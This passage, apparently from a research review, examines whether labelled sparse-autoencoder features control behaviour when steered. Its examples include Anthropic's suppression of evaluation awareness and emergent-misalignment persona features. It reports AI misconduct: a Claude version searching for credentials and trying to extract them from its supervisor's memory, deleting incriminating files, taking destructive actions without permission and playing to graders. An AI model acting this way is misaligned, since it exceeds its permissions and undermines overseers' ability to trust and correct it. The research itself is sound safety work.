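Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared these features with ones chosen by an existing method for detecting hallucinations. The hallucination-detection features moved the model's preference between answers about eleven times as far, without a detectable improvement in corrections. Of the features that method selected, 95.5% failed the test for superficial cues in every setting where it used them, so a large effect on the output did not guarantee that a feature was related to the model's errors.

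### Telling the explanations apart

When steering a labelled feature fails, there are at least four possible explanations. They predict different results in further tests:

| Explanation | Is the feature active during the behaviour? | Effect of a stronger push | Effect of editing many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Often not | Changes something else | No clear prediction |
| Right label without control | Yes | Behaviour persists until the text breaks down | Depends on whether the set includes features with control |
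| Too weak an intervention | Yes | Behaviour changes | Behaviour may change |
| Distributed behaviour | Yes, along with others | Little change | Behaviour changes |

Activation records are the easiest way to identify a wrong label. They suggest that the Gemma 2 features in the lying game are mislabelled, at least if "deception" means that the model is deceiving someone. The known-or-unknown features, however, do track what their labels describe.

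Testing several strengths can show whether an intervention was too weak. Galeone and colleagues amplified their feature 50-fold, so a weak intervention is unlikely to explain their result. But their feature was in layer 22 of 26, and Ronge and colleagues found that steering in late layers of Llama had little effect. Che and Li's feature was in layer 15 of the same Gemma model and had a large effect when steered strongly. When a correctly labelled feature fails to control a behaviour, the finding therefore applies only to that feature at that layer, because another feature for the same concept may behave differently.

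A larger edit can change fewer answers. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated the 16 features most aligned with a truth probe, they removed 13.9% of the residual stream's length. Ablating 16 features chosen for being both active and aligned with the probe removed only 5.7% but flipped twice as many answers, so a small edit doesn't explain the weak effect of the most aligned features.

The hardest explanation to distinguish from a lack of control is that the behaviour is spread across many features, because editing a single feature does little in either case. Che and Li repeated the swaps with the average difference between known and unknown names, a direction that can combine many features. In Gemma, replacing the direction's value on unknown names removed 61% of the difference in declining, compared with 7% for the single feature. This suggests that the concept matters in Gemma but that one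 feature captures little of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same replacement removed only 7%, although copying the value from unknown names to known ones reproduced 89%. Other parts of the model may compensate when the direction is removed.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows how a behaviour can be spread across features with different functions. In Qwen3-1.7B, the direction for refusing unanswerable questions split into features for standard refusal openings, apologies, official language and hedging. Steering the opening feature alone changed the next token to a refusal opening on all 30 questions tested. But only about a third of the answers made to start this way became refusals, and forcing the opening words directly gave the same rate. Checking only the first word would therefore have greatly overstated the feature's control over refusal.

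Kazei found no concentrated feature for confabulation, and suggests that a model confabulates by default when it tries to answer without knowing the fact. If so, there may be no "confabulation" feature to find or switch off. Lying in a game could be similar if it comes from the same machinery the model uses to pursue any goal, but nobody has shown that it does.

Researchers can't tell which of the four explanations fits the Llama results from the lying game. They would need activations recorded during the lies, success rates at several steering strengths, and edits to larger sets of features with random controls. For sandbagging, they would first need to run the random control to find out whether there is a failure to explain.

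## What happened when Anthropic steered Claude with labelled features?

Anthropic can test labelled features on its own production models because it has the weights and trains SAEs on the models. It has steered several versions of Claude since 2024, and since 2025 it has compared many of the results with random controls. Some features changed the behaviour their labels suggested, while others also changed other behaviour. Amplifying a feature for unsafe code made Claude refuse to do something unsafe.

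### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

The first systematic test came in October 2024, five months after Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias or political ideology, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. It measured general ability with two sets of multiple-choice questions, social bias with the BBQ benchmark, and political leanings with questions about abortion and immigration.

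Between −5 and 5, steering did little harm to general ability with any of the 29 features. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply. Anthropic called the moderate range a "sweet spot", but labels were an unreliable guide to what happened inside it. These are the effects of moving three of the features from −5 to 5:

| Feature | Effect on its own topic | Effect on another topic |
|---|---|---|
| "Gender bias awareness" | Gender bias score rose by 10% | Age bias score rose by 13% |
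| "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" | Anti-abortion answers rose by 50% | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6% |
| A feature for immigration | Anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9% | |

Amplifying the "gender bias awareness" feature increased bias, although its label suggests it would reduce it. The abortion feature moved answers about immigration more than five times as far as the immigration feature did, even though it did not appear to be active on text about immigration. Reading the passages that activate a feature would not have revealed this effect. Anthropic suggests that the underlying concepts may be correlated inside the model, so that pushing it towards one political position also pushes it towards others.

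Amplifying either the "Neutrality and Impartiality" feature or the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a steering strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the overall score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the benchmark. The neutrality feature may have reduced accuracy slightly.

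The figures are noisy because Anthropic estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers. Steering also changed how the model processed the question, not just how it answered. In a preliminary comparison, changing the prompt shifted the political answers about as precisely as steering did, so it wasn't clear that steering had any advantage over prompting.

### Suppressing the idea of being tested

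Anthropic later used steering to check whether other safety tests could be trusted. If Claude behaves well only when it recognises a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Claude sometimes mentions this recognition, which Anthropic calls evaluation awareness, but it could also affect Claude's behaviour without being mentioned. Anthropic therefore suppressed internal representations related to testing and watched for misconduct.

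Anthropic first compared the final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, with a version from earlier in training. It looked for features that had become more active on "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The four that stood out were labelled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". Anthropic added six other features and four contrastive vectors. A contrastive vector is the difference between the activations on two matched prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

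None of the ten feature labels is about testing an AI system. The closest include "Living in a simulation or dream" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God". The researchers had to guess from activations that these features might support evaluation awareness, so the experiment tested their guess more than it tested the labels.

On 100 honeypot prompts, the unsteered model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made it mention testing less. With some vectors it also misbehaved, on at most 8–9% of prompts, but for most vectors the rate was 0–5%. Ten random features of matched size reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misbehaviour, so a general disturbance of that size doesn't explain the result for the labelled features. This control is less informative about the contrastive vectors, which Anthropic scaled separately.

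The effect depended heavily on the test. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, suppression raised misconduct from zero to a few percent, or one or a few answers. On prompts about financial crimes, misconduct stayed at zero. The most striking examples came from automated audits, in which another AI model invents a scenario and probes Claude over many turns. In one audit, Claude managed a mine whose toxic runoff was poisoning nearby villages. The unsteered model said the scenario looked like a test and declined to take part. With "Fake or suspicious content" suppressed, the model kept putting production first after learning of 47 poisoned patients.

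Anthropic also checked whether these features matter without steering. It took 1,000 unsteered answers from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and excluded those that mentioned testing. Among the rest, the activations of the four features predicted which answers were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The features may therefore play a part in normal behaviour, but most of the variation has other causes.

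Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic stopped training on scenarios that resembled its honeypots. It then repeated the suppression with new vectors and somewhat different tests. Mentions of being tested became less frequent again, and misaligned behaviour in the audits rose modestly. Steering with random features had similar but weaker effects, so part of the rise probably came from steering itself, regardless of which features were used.

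Other tests of Opus 4.5 gave mixed results. Some of the vectors made blackmail slightly more common, while random features did not. Rates of sabotaging research and framing people for crimes did not change. On tests of flattery and of helping to deceive users, some vectors made the model's behaviour worse and others improved it, but random vectors sometimes had effects of the same size. Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness influenced Opus 4.5 noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5, but warned that the two experiments were not directly comparable.

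Anthropic then relied on contrastive vectors for this kind of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes three, built from matched prompts about recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The controls were vectors built from matched sentences with no bearing on safety, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one later model, reports a similar experiment with five such controls and 200 scenarios. The audit results for all four models can be set side by side, with the honeypot figures for Sonnet 4.5:

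| Model | Talk of being tested | Misaligned behaviour | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Fell with every vector | Rose from 0% to at most 8–9% on honeypots | Smaller fall in talk, no misconduct |
| Opus 4.5 | Usually fell | Rose modestly | Similar but weaker effects |
| Mythos Preview | Fell | Rose moderately, mostly as cooperation with misuse | Smaller or no clear effects |
| Mythos 5 | Fell clearly with one vector of three | Rose with two vectors of three | Comparable or smaller effects |

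The increases were small, and the behaviour involved was mild. In Mythos Preview, no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even under steering. In Mythos 5, the steered model often noted a concern in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway. Anthropic takes this as a sign that awareness of being tested increases the model's tendency to act on its concerns more than its tendency to notice them.

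### What outsiders made of these tests

The main question is what suppression removes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relates in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had also reported a modest rise in cooperation with misuse for that model, but acknowledged that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, the model would ask the same question about a suspicious request from a real user, and suppressing the question would remove a defence that works in practice. The steered model would then look worse than the deployed one. Mowshowitz commented that this explanation shouldn't be so difficult to test. In the later results for Mythos Preview, cooperation with misuse was again the behaviour that rose most, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

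A different complaint about Opus 4.5, from a researcher on a public forum, was that Anthropic had steered only the middle layer and that the model still sometimes said it was being tested. The researcher wanted Anthropic to try other layers and strengths until the model stopped saying this. Another contributor replied that the model might then just be keeping its suspicions to itself. The cards for the two later models describe steering at every layer, but they don't settle this disagreement, because a model steered that way can still suspect a test without saying so.

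Aranguri and Bloom found that the vector contrasting "testing" with "conversation" may also make a model more friendly and conversational, and Anthropic says its own experiments support this. In one of the most vivid examples from Sonnet 4.5, the unsteered model refused to delete files that incriminated it, but the model steered with a vector of the same name opened with "I'd be happy to help" and deleted them. The vector may have made the model more cheerful and compliant, which would explain this response about as well as a loss of evaluation awareness would.

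Most of the audit scores come from other Claude models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that agreement between evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions. Random controls don't rule this out, because the same evaluators score them.

### The "unsafe and risky code" feature

The clearest case of a label suggesting the wrong effect comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of partners in April 2026. An early version, used inside the company, had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it lacked the credentials to sign. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials, read the code that handled them, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

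A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout the session, and peaked when the model suggested using low-level tools to read that memory. Anthropic steered this feature at a range of strengths and let the model continue the session many times at each strength. Suppressing and amplifying the feature both reduced the search for credentials, whereas amplifying it should have increased the search if the feature drove the risky behaviour.

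Suppressing and amplifying the feature both reduced credential searches, but the model behaved differently in each case. With the feature suppressed, it never considered searching the supervisor's memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. When the feature was amplified, the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and often refused to continue. A developer who measured only the rate of credential searches would count both interventions as successes and miss the refusals.

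Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature also reduced the same behaviour when steered in either direction, but in their study the text was breaking down at the highest strengths. Anthropic saw refusals well before the output degraded. It reports the same pattern with features for overeager, deceptive or rule-breaking actions. It also says, without giving data, that in some other settings moderate amplification made the misaligned action more common and stronger amplification then made it rarer.

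Anthropic's explanation is that such features have a dual role. They represent the content of a forbidden action and also carry a negative connotation. A small push makes the idea more salient, so the model is more likely to act on it. A large push also sets off what Anthropic calls a guilt or refusal circuit, which overrides the action. Some invented numbers show how this could produce a curve that rises and then falls:

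| Steering | Model considers the action | Model refuses after considering it | Model carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| None | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| Moderate | 70% | 30% | 49% |
| Strong | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |

In this example, negative steering and strong positive steering give almost the same rate of misconduct. A team that tested only those two settings would miss the higher rate at settings between them.

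The evidence for the negative connotation is that, of Anthropic's emotion vectors, the ten most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all for negative and agitated emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But their cosine similarity to the feature was only 0.13. That is higher than usual for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it means that less than 2% of the feature's squared length lies along any one of those emotions. The ten are probably not independent evidence either, since vectors for hatred and rage are likely to resemble each other.

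A simpler explanation, which doesn't rely on emotional content, is that steering makes the model process the user's request as dangerous. Anthropic's standard method adds the vector at every token, including those in the request. If the feature detects unsafe code, amplifying it there may make the model refuse as it would refuse any dangerous request.

Splitting the vector would help to decide between the two explanations. On the dual-role account, steering with only the part that overlaps with negative emotions should cause refusals, while steering with the remainder should make the model search for credentials more often. Steering only on the tokens the model writes, not on the user's request, would test the simpler explanation, which predicts far fewer refusals in that case. A third test would disable refusal while amplifying the feature. If searches for credentials then became more common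 as the steering grew stronger, refusal must have been hiding the feature's other effect, though that result would fit both explanations.

Any such test should cover more than one session. Anthropic gives confidence intervals for the credential search, but every sample continues the same transcript, so the intervals don't capture how much results vary between tasks.

### Emotions before destructive actions

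Anthropic's tests of emotion vectors in the same model gave a clearer result. Anthropic built these vectors from stories about characters who feel a given emotion. It also built persona vectors by comparing the activations of models told to act with different personalities. Unlike SAE features, both kinds of vector get their names from the examples used to make them.

The behaviour in question was destructive action without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked to delete, overwriting another developer's work or changing a live database in answer to a question. Anthropic collected real sessions from internal use, cut each one off just before the destructive step, and let an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there. When the model stopped to reason first, it was less likely to do damage. Anthropic then steered with a large panel of vectors and features, and found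 three groups with reliable effects. It also measured how active the vectors in each group were in unsteered sessions:

| Vectors | Reasoning when amplified | Destructive actions when amplified | Natural activation before destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More | Higher |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer | Lower |
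| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer | Lower |

Steering with "peaceful" made the model more destructive, though someone choosing a safety control by its name might well have picked it. The label could still correctly identify an emotion without predicting how that emotion affects an agent with access to a database. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it reason first.

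In this case, natural activations alone would have correctly predicted the direction of all three effects, on a behaviour that matters for safety. But the case was favourable to correlational evidence, because Anthropic compared activations only for groups that had already shown reliable effects under steering. The agreement therefore doesn't show how often steering would confirm a correlation found first. The model also paused to reason in the comparison sessions, so the comparison may reflect the choice between pausing and acting more than the choice to destroy something.

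The same inference can fail, as it did for the "unsafe and risky code" feature. This feature was most active during the riskiest step, but amplifying it stopped the risky behaviour. Its activity may have reflected a recognition of danger that was too weak to change what the model did. Amplifying the negative emotion vectors also made the model more cautious, which gives the dual-role account some support here.

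A feature's activity can be hard to interpret even without steering. Anthropic found that a "fraud/deception" feature in Opus 4.5 was often active when someone asked the model to play a human character, including in a harmless exercise for training call-centre staff. Anthropic could not rule out that the model represented such roleplay as deceptive. The feature might just as well respond to any assumed identity.

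### Effects that changed during training

A feature's effect can also change as the model learns. Post-training turns a language model that has learned to predict text into an assistant. To find out whether post-training had caused the misconduct in Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the opening parts of problematic sessions to the model from before post-training and to the final model, and compared how they continued. The final model cheated on tasks and was overeager more often, but it was slightly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions.

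Anthropic tried to trace these changes to particular features and mostly failed. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and Anthropic found no clear relationship between a feature's effect under steering and whether training had made it more or less active. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data for commands or phrases from the bad behaviour worked better, and found examples that had directly reinforced that behaviour.

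This finding weakens an argument Anthropic had made about Sonnet 4.5. The "fake or suspicious content" feature had become more active on honeypots during training, and suppressing it made the final model misbehave. Anthropic inferred that the feature's growth had probably contributed to the decline in misconduct. But the inference depends on a given amount of activation having the same effect in the earlier and final versions of the model. The earlier version had reacted more strongly to the same kind of suppression, which was already a sign that the effect differed. On honeypots, some vectors raised the earlier version's rate of misconduct above the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%, while the final version stayed below it.

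Some of the drift may come from the SAE rather than the model. Anthropic trained the Mythos Preview SAE on one version of the model from post-training, and its directions may fit other versions less well. Either way, a developer who tests a feature, such as one labelled "deception", and then trains the model further can't assume that steering with it will still have the same effect.

### A concept the dictionary lacked

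During training on coding tasks, Mythos 5 sometimes seemed to consider how an automated grader would score its work. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, often detected this in certain kinds of task, and probes gave similar results. Anthropic also tried to measure it with SAEs but could not. It suspects that either the SAE dictionary lacks the relevant features or its way of interpreting features missed them, perhaps because awareness of a grader is a complex idea made up of several simpler ones.

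Anthropic therefore steered with three contrastive vectors instead of a labelled feature. It built them from prompts such as "The Assistant is writing code", with and without a statement that the code would be graded. Suppressing awareness of the grader made the model less likely, when writing to users, to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed instructions. The rewards for behaviour in training also fell, most of all with the vector most specific to exploiting a grader. The code itself changed little.

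The intervention looks well targeted, although Anthropic did not systematically measure other side effects and used a version of the model that differs from the final one in important ways. The result also shows that the lack of a label for a concept is only weak evidence that the model lacks that concept. If Anthropic had searched only its SAE labels, it might have concluded that the model did not take graders into account.

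### Steering as a hidden safeguard

In June 2026 Anthropic, which had previously used steering in testing, announced it as a safeguard in a released product, Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the general-access configuration of the model that Anthropic offers to selected partners as Mythos 5. When a user asks Fable 5 for help with risky biology or hacking, a classifier blocks the request or passes it to a weaker model, and the user can see which requests are affected. The system card of 9 June described a different approach for requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train one.

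According to the original text, quoted by Willison (2026), this safeguard would be invisible and would not switch to another model. It would make Claude less effective through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", which trains a small number of extra or existing weights. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, jc-aiwiki's online summary of the card, reports that the safeguard was expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

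Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic reversed the plan within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction. Under the revised card of 11 June, Anthropic treats these requests like the others. Its apps send them to the latest Claude Opus model and notify the user. Developers using the API receive a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have chosen automatic fallback.

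The revised card still describes some of the test results. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures that resembled "answer thrashing", in which the model keeps trying to write one word and produces another. Anthropic also saw signs of apparent distress, which it tracked through the model's output and internal probes. With the launched version, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the safeguard.

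These observations concern side effects, which can't be attributed to steering alone because the safeguard could use several methods. It is also unclear from the published wording whether any steering vector came from a labelled feature. The episode is therefore evidence about the risks of changing a model while people use it, but it provides little evidence about whether labels can be trusted.

The safeguard was also a less demanding use of steering than most safety uses would be, because it only had to make the model worse at certain tasks. The 2024 study had already shown that strong enough steering makes Claude worse at almost everything, so the difficult part is limiting the damage to the intended requests. Secrecy would have made damage to other requests harder to find. Goodfire's customers chose their own feature settings and could compare the results, but a Fable 5 user who got a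 wrong answer would have had no way to tell whether it was a deliberate handicap or an ordinary mistake.

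## When steering changes behaviour, how can we tell that the labelled feature was responsible?

Steering some labelled features does change the behaviour their labels describe, but the label may still not explain the change. Strong steering can damage the model, move it along a broader direction that overlaps with the feature, or produce broken text that an automated judge misclassifies. The strongest successes so far involve features for malicious characters and for refusing requests.

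### Persona features

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it give malicious answers on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind this change. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose average activation had risen most. They steered the original model with each one, then adjusted the steering strength for the 40 most effective so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. Turning up the ten features that remained made the original model misaligned, and turning them down made the fine-tuned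 models less misaligned.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also distinguished jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play an unrestrained character from ordinary prompts, with an AUROC of 0.96. When the researchers increased its activation, the model answered like a cartoon villain. Its activation alone separated all the misaligned models they tested from the aligned ones, so the feature both tracked and controlled the behaviour.

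However, Wang and colleagues selected the features by their effects and labelled them afterwards. Their result shows that a feature that strongly affects behaviour can have a sensible label, but not that searching the labels would have found it. The label "toxic persona" also covers only some kinds of misalignment. Steering with that feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

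OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), describes two further limits. Suppressing the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering strong enough to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent or cut them short, and OpenAI compares such steering to a "blunt instrument".

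### Did the labels help?

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used labels to choose which features to steer. In four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, they listed the features whose activation changed most after harmful fine-tuning, then chose 25 to 39 per model, favouring labels on topics such as jailbreaks, manipulation and mockery. About 20% of the chosen features could make a well-behaved model misaligned while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. The strongest, "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

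Three of the four successful Llama features also appear in an earlier search by Arditi and Chen (2025), *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*. The two teams selected features differently but used the same SAEs, so the agreement isn't fully independent.

For their control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features per model from the same lists. They recorded the highest misalignment rate that each feature reached within the limit on incoherence. These are the averages:

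| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features from the same lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

This is among the best evidence that labels help. Both groups consisted of features with large changes in activation, so the main difference was that someone had read the labels of one group. The researchers also favoured features that appeared on the lists for several subjects, which may explain part of the gap. About four in five of the chosen features still failed, and the size of a feature's change in activation did not predict how well it steered.

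The random control applies only to steering that causes misalignment, whereas a safety team would want to remove misalignment. The features that caused it most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from the fine-tuned models, but some features with unrelated labels did. In the Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, for example, turning up the feature labelled "Polite uncertainty markers" cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%.

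OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports something similar for GPT-4o. The ten features that best restored good behaviour included "sad news" and "quotes in official announcements". Many of the most effective features caused little misalignment when turned down. An "assistant persona" feature brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1%, while each of the others increased incoherence. A drop in bad behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a feature's label is correct, because steering the model towards sober text may be enough to cause the drop.

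One feature can also drive behaviours that seem unrelated. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) found that the same feature was the strongest driver of both broad misalignment and inappropriate validation of users' beliefs. It raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. They called it "provocative" because it responded to heated political argument and made the model's answers incendiary. A team that tested only validation could have labelled the feature "flattery", and steering would have seemed to confirm the label.

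### Refusal features and their costs

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and found fewer than 100 that were active on at least two tokens. They steered with these features on 250 other prompts and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently.

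The table gives results with the feature clamped to two strengths, and with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics:

| Setting | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
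| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The feature clearly controls refusal, but steering with it didn't make the model better at deciding what to refuse. Without steering, the model refused harmful prompts 52 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The gap was 50 points at a steering strength of 10 and only 28 at 12. So "refusal" is a fair label for this feature, but "recognises harmful requests" would not be.

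Steering did better than the system prompt on a second set of harmless prompts, which were worded to look dangerous. The model refused at most 45.6% of them under steering and 55.2% with the system prompt. Both methods made the model more resistant to attacks spread over several turns, whose average success rate fell from 55.9% to 32.6% with the stronger steering and to 29.4% with the system prompt.

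The loss of accuracy suggests that steering damaged the model generally. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so it was getting questions wrong rather than declining them. On MMLU it chose option C much more often than any other. When they steered with a feature for philosophy, accuracy fell at least as far in some tests, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage was therefore not specific to refusal. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off, with refusals of harmful prompts rising from 59.8% to 80.0% while MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

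The philosophy feature is a control for the cost of steering, but not for its benefit. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a refusal feature with a random one in two small Qwen3 models. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on one set of prompts:

| Steering | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
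| None | 68.5% | 3.2% |
| Refusal feature | 95.0% | 51.6% |
| Random feature | 2.3% | 3.1% |

Steering with the random feature did not raise refusals, so not just any steering would have caused the increase. But comparing the refusal feature with the random one overstates the refusal feature's effect. The fair baseline is the unsteered model, which already refused 68.5% of the unsafe prompts.

The figure for the random feature is also hard to interpret because He and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Gibberish usually contains no such phrase, so it would count as an answer to the request. With very strong steering, even the refusal feature reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero, which He and colleagues attribute to disrupted reasoning. They did not test general ability under steering.

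A feature may also change behaviour because it overlaps with a broader refusal direction. He and colleagues first found the layer where such a direction, computed from the raw activations without an SAE, worked best. They then tested the candidate features in that layer and kept the most effective one, which may work because of this overlap. If so, the label would be correct, but the feature might have no advantage over steering along the whole direction.

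### Comparing features with ordinary steering

Researchers often defend SAE features as more precise than ordinary steering vectors. A fair test of this claim compares edits of equal size, but *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows that matching the total size is not enough.

Their main experiments measured how strongly two kinds of edit affected refusal in Gemma-2-9B. One edited a group of SAE features in a single layer, and the other, dense steering, used one direction computed from the raw activations. The outcome was the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe and coherent answer. For edits of the same size, a larger share means more control over refusal, though not a safer model.

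The usual form of dense steering acts on every layer. Against this baseline, the SAE edit had a clear advantage. Luo and colleagues then applied dense steering only at the SAE's layer. In a further test, they also restricted it to directions that the edited SAE features could jointly produce. The table gives the SAE edit's result minus the result for each kind of dense steering:

| Approximate size of edit | Dense steering at all layers | Dense steering at the same layer | Same layer, within the SAE's directions |
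|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | +0.094 | −0.034 | −0.006 |
| 0.20 | +0.104 | −0.058 | −0.037 |
| 0.30 | +0.066 | −0.286 | −0.204 |

The advantage reversed because the original baseline had spread its change over the whole model, while the SAE edit concentrated its change in one place. Only the −0.006 was too small to distinguish from zero. At the largest size, the SAE edit also reduced GSM8K accuracy by about 12 percentage points more than same-layer dense steering did.

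Editing the highest-ranked features one at a time changed the outcome by at most 0.04, and by less than 0.002 on average. Larger effects required editing hundreds of features at once, so they don't validate any single feature's label. Luo and colleagues deliberately derived the SAE edit and the dense direction from the same contrast between prompts, to compare two ways of making an edit. They don't claim to have discovered a new safety concept with the SAE.

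The SAE edit had a larger advantage in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.30 to 0.38, and also did better in Gemma-2-27B. But for these models, Luo and colleagues compared it only with dense steering at all layers. In a same-layer comparison, the advantage might remain, or it might reverse as it did in Gemma-2-9B.

They also tested strengthening refusal in Gemma-2-9B, which is the change a safety team would want. Without steering, the model complied with 91% of the harmful prompts. Dense steering reduced compliance to 30% and lowered scores by about 3 percentage points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU. Amplifying SAE features to reach the same compliance level lowered them by 19 and 6 points. The side effects that O'Brien and colleagues found may therefore come partly from using SAE features.

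### When the judge is wrong

Most of these studies use another language model to judge the answers, and steered text can mislead it. Only 31% of answers were coherent at the highest steering strength that Luo and colleagues tried on Gemma-2-9B. One person read 30 of the incoherent answers that the judge had marked unsafe and found them all meaningless. Of 30 coherent answers marked unsafe after a more moderate SAE edit, 25 were harmful. Checking coherence removed the worst errors in this small sample.

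The check was not enough in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Luo and colleagues scored the same answers with two judges. Llama Guard classifies text as safe or unsafe, while a classifier from HarmBench, a set of safety tests, decides whether the answer does what the harmful request asked. These are the shares of answers that each judge marked as harmful, after the coherence check:

| Model and edit | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
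|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, dense steering | 0.423 | 0.363 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SAE edit | 0.477 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAE edit | 0.355 | 0.347 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the SAE edit looks slightly stronger than dense steering by Llama Guard's figures, but it had almost no real effect by the other judge's. The prompts don't explain the disagreement, because the judges nearly agreed on Llama's answers to prompts from the same collection. The SAE edit also removed much of Gemma-2-2B's ability to reason. The edited model scored 44 to 50 percentage points lower on GSM8K than the same model under dense steering of matched size. It was probably writing text that looked unsafe and was fluent enough to pass the coherence check, but didn't carry out the request.

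A single ability test can also miss damage. When Luo and colleagues edited 1,600 random features in Gemma-2-9B, MMLU accuracy hardly changed and 99% of answers stayed coherent, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70% to 38%. Multi-step problems may reveal more damage because an error at any step can make the final answer wrong.

### Side effects on safeguards

Steering with unrelated features can also weaken a model's safeguards. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured such side effects in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered with contrastive vectors for traits such as openness that have no explicit connection with refusal. They didn't test SAE features, but they expect their findings to carry over because both kinds of steering add a direction to the residual stream.

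The side effects were hard to predict from the traits' names. A vector for coordinating with other AIs, which might sound risky, made models more resistant to harmful requests. Another vector made Qwen models refuse harmless requests far more often.

The overlap between a vector and the refusal direction predicted side effects much better. Under one kind of adversarial prompt, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation in side effects in five of the six models, though it predicted nothing in the smallest. But removing the overlapping part of a vector before steering reduced the average side effect by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models.

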